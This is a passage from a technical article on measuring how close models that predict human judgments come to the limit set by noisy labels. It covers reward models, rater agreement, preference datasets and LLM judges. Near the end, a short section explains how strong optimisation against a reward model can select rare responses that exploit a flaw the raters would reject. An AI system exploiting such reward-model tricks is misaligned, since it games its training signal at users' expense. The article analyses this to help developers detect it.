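This is smallest when q equals p, and the minimum is called the entropy of the vote share. The entropy is 0.199 for a 95:5 pair, 0.562 for a 75:25 pair and 0.693 for an evenly split pair, so the lowest expected log loss on the invented dataset is

0.4 × 0.199 + 0.3 × 0.562 + 0.3 × 0.693 = 0.456.

Always answering 50% gives a log loss of 0.693. If the lowest attainable log loss is 0.456, a reward model with a log loss of 0.52 has made (0.693 − 0.52)/(0.693 − 0.456), or 73%, of the possible improvement.

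A predictor that gives the popular answer on every pair with 99% confidence reaches the accuracy ceiling of 75.5%, but its log loss is 1.14, far worse than that of a coin toss. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would have a similar effect, since it makes the probabilities more extreme without changing any choices. A developer can often correct this overconfidence by fitting a single scaling factor on separate data.

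Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, report accuracy, Brier score and log loss together, and their results show why this is useful. They trained several kinds of reward model on HelpSteer3, a large public dataset of human preferences, and tested them on PPE-P, a benchmark of human choices. The model with the lowest log loss was right 61.4% of the time, clearly better than chance, but its log loss of 0.732 was worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by always predicting 50%.

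*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found similar overconfidence on MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 response pairs with four raters each. One leading reward model gave its preferred response an average probability of 84% on pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the average was still 76%. A smaller model that Zhang and colleagues trained on every individual vote had lower averages, 67% and 58%.

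The minimum log loss is as hard to estimate from a few votes as the accuracy ceiling. If an analyst treated the observed five-vote splits as the true vote shares, the estimated minimum for the invented dataset would be 0.352 instead of 0.456, and a perfect forecaster would seem to have a lot of room to improve.

### Re-reading a result on research reports

"Deep research" systems search the web and write long reports. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a grading rubric for each research question. A language model uses the rubric to score two reports, and the rubric passes if the report people preferred gets the higher score.

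Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, supplied the preferences. Three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. Lv and colleagues call this a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels. Their best model reached 65.68% accuracy, and they conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs rather than the model's limitations.

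However, the test label was the majority choice of three experts, and the agreement rate between two experts is not the ceiling for that label. If the experts voted independently, an agreement rate of 71.4% implies a ceiling between 71% and 83% for predicting one expert's choice, by the formula for the ceiling's range. For predicting the majority choice of three, the ceiling is between 71% and 92%.

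| Assumption about the vote shares | Ceiling for a majority of three | Model's normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts unanimous on 43% of pairs, evenly split on the rest | 71% | 73% |
| Beta distribution | 85% | 45% |
| Same vote share on every pair | 92% | 37% |

The first row is an extreme case that would be surprising in real data. Under the more plausible beta distribution, the model has made less than half of the possible improvement over guessing. The test set also had only about 565 pairs, so the 95% interval for the model's accuracy runs from roughly 62% to 70%. The data therefore neither support nor rule out the conclusion that ambiguous pairs cause most of the remaining error. A fourth vote on a random subset of the pairs would narrow the range of possible ceilings.

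The ceiling also varies by topic. The experts' kappa was 0.503 on law and regulation but 0.348 on the arts. If each report in a pair was equally likely to win, these kappas correspond to agreement of about 75% and 67%. The ceiling for a majority of three is therefore 75% to 94% for law and 67% to 89% for the arts, so a model could score lower on the arts without being worse at judging them.

### Re-reading a result on graphic design

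Zhu and colleagues describe their ceiling of 74.1% as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four, which is the lower leave-one-rater-out bound. But their formula divides the larger number of votes by five, which gives the upper bound. The two bounds differ only when the designers split 3–2, as they did on almost half of the pairs.

| Split | Share of pairs | By the formula | By the description |
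|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% |
| All pairs | 100% | 74.1% | 60.2% |

A single designer therefore matches the majority of the other four 60.2% of the time. The trained model matched the majority of all five designers 61.1% of the time. The vote splits imply that a sixth designer, voting independently, would match that majority 61% to 62% of the time, so the model is about as accurate as a typical designer. Zhu and colleagues instead place it 13 points below a single rater.

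The model could still be much better. With these splits, the ceiling for predicting the majority of five independent designers is between 70% and 81%, and a beta distribution gives an estimate of about 76%. The model's normalised score is therefore between 36% and 55%. On the unanimous pairs, where the ceiling is at least 90%, the model was right 65.3% of the time, only slightly more often than on the 3–2 splits (60.2%).

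Zhu and colleagues also warn that an accuracy above 78% is suspect and very likely means that validation data leaked into training or that the labels are wrong. Since the ceiling could be as high as 81%, a score of 79% would not prove either. The same five designers judged every pair in their group, so a model trained on their votes could learn tastes they happen to share. It could then predict their votes better than those of five new designers, and might even exceed 81% without leaked data or wrong labels. But if the ceiling for these five designers is near 70%, a score of 75% would already be suspect.

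### Which preference datasets have enough votes

According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book about training on human feedback, the largest recent public datasets of human preferences for language models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Developers can calculate a ceiling only if a dataset keeps the individual votes, including dissenting ones.

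*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) fails the second condition. It collected three to five ratings for each pair, on a scale from "much better" to "much worse", then kept the three that agreed most and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. The weighted kappa between raters was 0.890 among the remaining 40,476 pairs.

That is useful evidence that the labels are consistent, but it overstates how predictable people are. Suppose five raters judge each pair in the invented dataset and the analyst keeps the three votes that agree most. Any five two-way votes include at least three identical ones, so the three kept votes are always unanimous. Agreement would be 100% even on the evenly split pairs. The label would be the majority vote of the original five, and its true ceiling would still be 81.8%. On a graded scale, the three closest ratings can differ, so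 this selection inflates agreement less, but it still inflates it.

Raters agree much less in unfiltered votes. Zhang and colleagues released the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the NVIDIA series, including pairs left out of the published version of HelpSteer2. The weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. If raters are equally strict, these values are close to the reliability of a single rating. The ceiling on the correlation with one rater's graded preferences is the square root of that reliability, or about 0.52 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. On 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference.

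A ceiling also depends on who the raters are. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged each MultiPref pair. A ceiling estimated from all four votes applies to a rater who is equally likely to be a crowdworker or an expert. Separate ceilings for the two groups would each rest on only two votes per pair. The same paper uses PersonalLLM, a synthetic dataset in which several reward models, rather than people, score the responses, so disagreement among those scores does not measure the ceiling for predicting humans.

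| Dataset | Votes per pair | Agreement | What the votes allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | Weighted kappa 0.268 | A range of several points |
| HelpSteer2, all votes | 3 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.389 | A range that is wide for pairs with three votes |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 kept | Weighted kappa 0.890 | No reliable ceiling for an ordinary rater |
| Designs, Zhu and colleagues | 5 | 57.6% | 63% to 69% for one designer, 70% to 81% for a majority of five |
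| Research reports, Lv and colleagues | 3 | 71.4% | 71% to 83% for one expert, 71% to 92% for a majority of three |

The kappas and the percentages are not comparable, because weighted kappa gives partial credit for near-agreement and corrects for chance.

### Ties and close calls

Researchers often leave out contested pairs. *DualEval*, for example, reports the reward model's accuracy only on pairs with a clear human winner. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) excludes pairs on which the raters' average preference is close to zero, such as when two raters slightly prefer one response and one slightly prefers the other. Wang and colleagues likewise exclude pairs with an overall tie from their training data.

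Removing uncertain labels can make training more efficient, but removing them from a test set raises the ceiling, as discarding tied pairs did in the earlier example. The table shows the first reward model from above, which makes the same choices in every row.

| Test labels | Accuracy | Ceiling | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random rater, all pairs | 71.0% | 75.5% | 82% |
| Majority of three, all pairs | 73.8% | 80.0% | 79% |
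| Majority of three, unanimous pairs only | 85.7% | 92.3% | 84% |

The same model's accuracy rises by almost 15 points, while its normalised score varies by no more than five points. Even the unanimous pairs have a ceiling below 100%, because some panels are unanimous only by chance.

Researchers can also lower the ceiling by choosing pairs that are hard to tell apart. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, since a model learns little from comparing a good report with an obviously bad one. This makes sense for training data, but it makes the test harder for both people and models, so accuracy on it is not comparable with accuracy on ordinary pairs.

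The rating form matters for the same reason. Lambert points out that a scale with an even number of points doesn't allow ties, so undecided raters have to vote more or less at random. The ceiling has to come from votes treated in the same way as the test labels, whether ties become random votes, a third answer or missing data.

### Benchmarks with checked answers

Some benchmarks do not depend on raters' preferences. In mathematics, for instance, a developer can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one and test whether the reward model scores the correct one higher. Only mistakes in the answer key lower the ceiling, so if 2% of the labels are wrong, the ceiling is 98%.

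RewardBench contains many pairs of this kind. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 2,985 two-way tasks in four categories: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that the best models exceeded 95% accuracy by May 2025, which would be impossible if the labels were as noisy as single votes in the invented dataset.

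A benchmark can have a high ceiling and still be a poor test. In RewardBench's mathematics section, the correct responses present their final answers in a different format from the incorrect ones, so a model can score well by recognising the format. GPT-4 labelled some of the difficult chat tasks, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments.

RM-Bench, a later benchmark, avoids some of these problems. For its chat section, RM-Bench takes a good response written by a single language model and inserts an error, sometimes by changing only one word. People then check that the original is correct and the altered version is not. The best conventional reward model that Wang and colleagues trained scored 82.4% on RM-Bench overall. If the ceiling is about 100%, that model's normalised score is 65%, lower than the 82% of the invented reward model, whose raw accuracy was 71%. A gain of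 two points would also close nearly half of the remaining gap in the invented dataset, but only about a ninth of it on RM-Bench. For these reasons, a developer shouldn't average accuracies from the two kinds of benchmark or rank models by the result.

### Reporting checklist

A report on a reward model's accuracy should include:

- who the raters were, how many judged each pair, and how their votes became the test label
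- how many pairs the analyst removed because of ties, disagreement or invalid responses
- the accuracy, the chance level and the ceiling, all for the same label and the same pairs
- the method used to estimate the ceiling, with both bounds if the votes cannot settle its value
- the normalised score, with an interval from resampling pairs and raters together
- rater-rater agreement, under that name
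- accuracy by degree of consensus, and log loss with its estimated minimum
- the individual votes, including dissenting ones, with an anonymous code for each rater

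## Telling a limit in the labels from a fault in the model

An accuracy of 64% can be close to the best possible. In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) modelled how people judge similarity. In their task, a person sees uncaptioned photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Random guessing matches the person's choice a third of the time.

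Their model describes each of 1,854 objects by 49 numbers, each standing for a property such as being colourful or related to animals. It multiplies the matching numbers of two objects and adds the products to get their similarity. It predicts that people will reject the object left over from the most similar pair.

Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) had tested an earlier version in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*. They showed 1,000 new triplets to 25 people each and, after discarding suspect answers, kept the 614 triplets that still had at least 20. An average of 67.3% of people gave the most common answer to a triplet, which the researchers took as the ceiling. The model was right 63.7% of the time, so its normalised score was

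(63.7 − 33.3) / (67.3 − 33.3) = 89%.

The model is probably even closer to the limit than that, because the average majority share is a plug-in estimate, which overestimates the ceiling. If the vote shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, the 67.3% ceiling is about 1.5 points too high, and the normalised score is about 93%.

The test was useful despite its low ceiling. Zheng and colleagues also made predictions from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that software derives from text. These predictions were right 40% to 49% of the time, far below the ceiling.

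The limit applies to predicting the answer of an unknown person. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) showed some people the same triplet again after 16 to 20 other triplets. They estimated a ceiling of 86.3% for predicting a particular person from the consistency of that person's answers. They caution that this is an upper estimate because the repeats came so soon, but the gap between this ceiling and the limit for an unknown person suggests that much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people.

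### When the ceiling explains only part of a low score

Cumlin tested DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts how good recorded speech sounds, on 2,500 clips from the NISQA dataset. Each clip had five ratings, and he calculated the ceilings with ρ-Perfect.

| Clips | Model's correlation | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 92% |
| Bandpass filtered | 0.934 | 0.969 | 96% |
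| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 76% |
| Bursty distortions | 0.392 | 0.701 | 56% |

If the model had reached 92% of the ceiling on the clips with bursty distortions, its correlation there would have been 0.64. Noisier labels therefore explain about half of the drop from 0.87 to 0.39. Cumlin concludes that both a better model and more reliable ratings would help.

The other half of the drop could occur even if the model's mistakes are no larger on these clips. A correlation depends on how large the mistakes are compared with the differences between clips, and clips with the same kind of damage may all sound similarly bad. If the mean ratings are equally noisy in every subset, the ceilings imply that true scores vary only a tenth as much among the bursty clips as among all clips. The model's mistakes, apart from any constant bias, would then be smaller on the bursty clips. An analyst could check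 this by calculating the mean squared error in each subset and subtracting the rater noise, as PRMSE does.

The ceiling explains even less in *UrbanAlign*, in which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) predict how people will compare two street photographs. Their system uses a general-purpose AI model to score visible features, such as lighting and greenery, then turns the scores into a prediction using human judgments of similar pairs. To estimate the ceiling, they randomly split each pair's raters into two groups and measured how often the groups' majority labels agreed.

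| Quality | Groups of raters agree | System, ties excluded | System, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 81.6% | 81.8% | 76.9% |
| Beautiful | 82.9% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Lively | 78.4% | 69.4% | 65.4% |
| Wealthy | 85.7% | 74.2% | 71.2% |
| Boring | 85.5% | 70.6% | 68.8% |
| Depressing | 86.7% | 68.5% | 62.5% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the safety category is "fully solved within the noise margin", because the system's 81.8% matches the 81.6% agreement between the two groups. But agreement between two groups, like agreement between two raters, is a lower bound on the ceiling. Raters had three options (left, right or equal), so by Cover and Hart's formula, the ceiling for predicting one group's majority label is between 81.6% and 90.1%.

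The two figures also seem to cover different labels. The system's 81.8% excludes pairs that people called equal. The human figure must include these ties, because the kappa of 0.674 between the groups implies 44% agreement by chance, which is impossible with only two answers. With ties included, the system scores 76.9%, almost five points below human agreement. The 81.8% also comes from only 49 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues report a 95% interval of 69.4% to 91.8% for it.

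The low scores are more informative than the match on safety, because human agreement is a lower bound on the ceiling, and a system that scores below it must also be below the ceiling. For the boring and depressing categories, even the top of the system's 95% interval is below human agreement. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to people having different thresholds. However, their raters agreed more about which street was depressing than about which was safe, so noisy labels can't explain why the system did worse on the depressing category than on safety.

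### Finding the cause of a low score

An analyst can start with items on which nearly everyone agrees. The ceiling on the 95:5 pairs in the invented dataset is 95%, so a model that scores 80% there has a fault. A model can also reach the ceiling on these pairs and have a fault elsewhere. The first reward model in the previous section reaches 95% on them but only 60% on the 75:25 pairs, where the ceiling is 75%.

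Comparing the model's errors with the vote splits across the whole dataset helps to distinguish label noise from a fault in the model. If label noise causes most of the errors, accuracy should be high on clear items and fall towards chance as the votes approach an even split. A model that does almost equally badly on clear and contested items, like the graphic-design model of Zhu and colleagues, fails to capture something that people see.

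The next step is to collect new votes on the model's errors, and one new vote per error is not enough. That reward model disagrees with the original vote on 290 of the 1,000 pairs, and the best possible predictor disagrees on 245. In both cases, a new rater would side with the predictor on about 150 of those pairs, because the chance that one vote on a pair goes against the predictor and the next goes in its favour is p(1 − p), whichever answer the predictor gave.

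A developer can detect the difference by collecting several new votes on each error. Suppose the developer collects 20 per error and looks for pairs on which at least 14 people reject the model's answer. The reward model's errors would include about 62 such pairs, and the best predictor's only about nine. The original vote should not count towards the 14, since the developer selected these pairs because that vote went against the model.

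Correcting labels only where they disagreed with the model would inflate its score. If the developer replaced those 290 labels with the majority of the new votes and kept the other 710, the reward model's accuracy would rise from 71% to about 86%, although even a perfect predictor's expected accuracy against an unlimited panel is at most 85%. Some of the 710 labels matched the model only by chance, so a fair correction also needs new votes on a random sample of those pairs.

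Developers can also check whether more data or a different model still improves the score. In the odd-one-out task, Hebart and colleagues increased the dataset from 1.46 million to 4.70 million judgments. The new model scored 64.1%, compared with 64.6% for the original, while ceilings from three sets of repeated triplets ranged from 67.7% to 68.9%. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) applies a new general-purpose method to several datasets, including this one, and reports that the resulting dimensions match those of models built for particular tasks. *VICE* (2022) reports that another method "rivals or outperforms" the original. Together with the measured ceiling, these results suggest that there is little room for improvement.

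A plateau in accuracy is weak evidence on its own of a limit in the labels, because similar models can have the same weakness. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an openly available model, average accuracy barely changed, from 72.2% to 72.5%. Human agreement averaged 83.5%, so both versions were well below the ceiling. Both used the same procedure for turning feature scores into choices. That procedure had already raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.9% to 72.2%, which shows how much one component can limit accuracy.

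Accuracy can also stay the same while a model improves in other ways. With the larger odd-one-out dataset, Hebart and colleagues' model better predicted similarity ratings within a category, such as between two animals, on seven of eight datasets. Random triplets seldom test such fine distinctions.

Finally, the developer should check that the model had the information the raters had. People in the odd-one-out task saw photographs and could group a tomato with a lipstick because both were red. Word vectors contain no information about the photographs, which may partly explain their low accuracy. The developer can test for this by giving new raters only the model's input and asking them to predict the original raters' answers. If the new raters also do badly, missing information is a likely cause. If they do well, the input was sufficient and the model failed to use it.

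### Scores above the ceiling

A score above the ceiling can be due to luck, especially if it is the best of many scores. Suppose 20 developers submit predictors that give the popular answer on all 700 pairs that have one and guess independently on the 300 evenly split pairs. Each has an expected accuracy of 75.5%, but the highest of the 20 scores will be about 77.1% on average. Retesting the winner on new votes removes this advantage.

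New votes can also expose leaked labels. If a predictor at the ceiling has memorised the test votes on 10% of the pairs, it will score about 78.0%. Its score will fall to about 74.9% against votes from new raters on the same pairs, because one memorised vote predicts a new rater's vote less accurately than the popular answer does.

If the score stays high with new votes from the same population, the estimated ceiling may be too low. The analyst may have used rater-rater agreement, forgotten the Spearman–Brown correction or estimated the ceiling on harder items. The raters whose labels were used to estimate the ceiling may also have had a harder task than those who labelled the test set, as in CIFAR-10H, where people labelled shrunken photographs.

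Biases shared by the model and the raters are harder to detect. New votes from the same pool of raters would not reveal them, but votes from a separate group might. To test for a layout bias, the developer can swap the left and right responses and collect the votes again.

### Problems that a score at the ceiling can hide

A predictor can match people's choices as well as possible without matching what they would endorse after learning more. A reward model trained on quick votes may learn to favour a confident answer with a mistake that most raters overlook. More votes under the same conditions would only confirm the preference. To find such cases, a developer needs to check the facts or show raters the mistake and ask them again.

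People may also object to how others use an accurate prediction. Zhang and colleagues warn that automated maps of how streets look to people could reinforce stereotypes about neighbourhoods. They recommend using the predictions to decide which streets need repairs rather than to produce discriminatory rankings. A system could predict perfectly which street looks safer to strangers without measuring how much crime happens there.

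Optimisation creates another problem because it searches for responses that are rare in the test set. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a trick that gets the reward model's highest score, but people would reject the response. Only about 0.2% of random pairs would include such a response, so the flaw could lower accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points, far too little to notice in a test with 1,000 votes.

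Now suppose a developer generates 1,000 responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. At least one response will contain the trick 63% of the time, and the reward model will select a response that does. With 16 responses per prompt, this would happen only 1.6% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will behave under strong optimisation. A better test is to collect human votes on the responses that the optimisation selects, and to repeat this as the optimisation becomes stronger.

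### When the question is the problem

Sometimes the ceiling is low because raters do not know what they are being asked. Mao (2026) found an example in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, which tests whether computer systems can generate useful research questions when given only astronomy papers published before a certain date. A judge then reads the abstracts of later papers and decides whether researchers answered each question, partially addressed it, posed it without resolving it, or did not address it.

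To check these labels, Mao judged 90 questions and had a professional annotation team, working as a single rater, and five language models judge the same ones. Mao does not count as an expert in the study. Neither Mao nor the team could see which system had written a question or what the models had answered.

| Raters compared | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Mao and the professional team | 0.17 |
| Mao and each language model | −0.03 to 0.10 |
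| Professional team and each language model | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Two language models | 0.20 to 0.71 |

The two human raters gave the same label on only 41% to 44% of items. If we treat them as random raters from one population, Cover and Hart's formula gives a ceiling of between about 41% and 63% for predicting one person's label. This range is rough because there were only 90 items and the raters seem to have applied different standards. Mao labelled nine questions "not addressed", and the professional team labelled 24.

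Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from different companies, agreed on 67 of the 90 questions, for a kappa of 0.60. Mao warns that using this figure to certify an automated judge would overstate its reliability threefold. Two models that perfectly predicted the most common human answer would always agree, but so would two models with identical faults. In Mao's study, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had the highest kappa, 0.71, partly because both almost never chose "answered".

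Mao concludes that the main fault is in the set of labels, partly because the professional team agreed with the original judge, GPT-4.1, no better on the items the team felt most confident about. Mao also replaced the label names with neutral codes but kept their definitions. GPT-4.1's new answers had a kappa of only 0.57 with its old ones, so the definitions alone evidently did not settle what the labels meant.

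The labels still carried some information. When Mao paired questions with papers retrieved for other questions, the share of questions that GPT-4.1 judged to have received any attention fell from 74% to 20%. Three judge models also never reversed the order of the question-generating systems in the comparisons Mao tested, although some comparisons ended in ties at zero. The labels may therefore support some comparisons between systems under a fixed judge, but a statement such as "39% of the questions were answered" depends heavily on the judge.

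A low ceiling alone does not show that a question is bad. The odd-one-out task has a ceiling of about 67%, but people were fairly consistent when they saw the same triplet again, and the model's predictions generalised to new triplets. Asking the same human raters some of Mao's questions again would help show whether the raters had stable standards that differed from one another or were uncertain each time.

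### What better instructions and expert raters can change

Clearer instructions help when people are answering different questions. Someone asked for the odd one out among a tomato, a lipstick and a rock might choose the rock because the other two are red, or the lipstick because the other two can be thrown. If people were split evenly among three criteria that each singled out a different object, no predictor could be right more than a third of the time. Telling everyone which criterion to use could raise the ceiling to almost 100%.

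*Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes a version of the task with such instructions, in which separate groups judged the same 190 objects by appearance, by function and other conceptual attributes, or by where people would find them. But each instruction defines a different target, so a model that predicts judgments of appearance may fail to predict which objects people find similar when they aren't told what to look for.

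For the astronomy questions, Mao recommends fewer labels and criteria that raters can check. For example, "Does a later paper report the measurement that the question asks for?" leaves less room for interpretation than "Has later evidence substantially answered the question?" Mao also proposes measuring agreement between people before scoring any automated judge against the labels.

Expert raters help most when disagreement comes from missing knowledge. They can spot a false medical claim that others miss, but their expertise doesn't help them decide where "partially addressed" ends and "answered" begins. Experts can also disagree about quality, as Lv and colleagues' experts did on research reports. A ceiling estimated from experts' votes applies only to predicting experts' judgments.

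Before relabelling a whole dataset, a developer can have two groups of raters label the same randomly chosen items, one with the old instructions and one with the new. With two votes per item in each group, detecting a rise in agreement from 70% to 80% takes roughly 300 items. The developer should then collect more votes on some items to see whether the most common answers differ between the groups. If agreement rises and the most common answers stay the same, the new instructions have probably removed confusion. If many of them change, the raters are now answering a different question, and the developer has to decide whether it is the right one.
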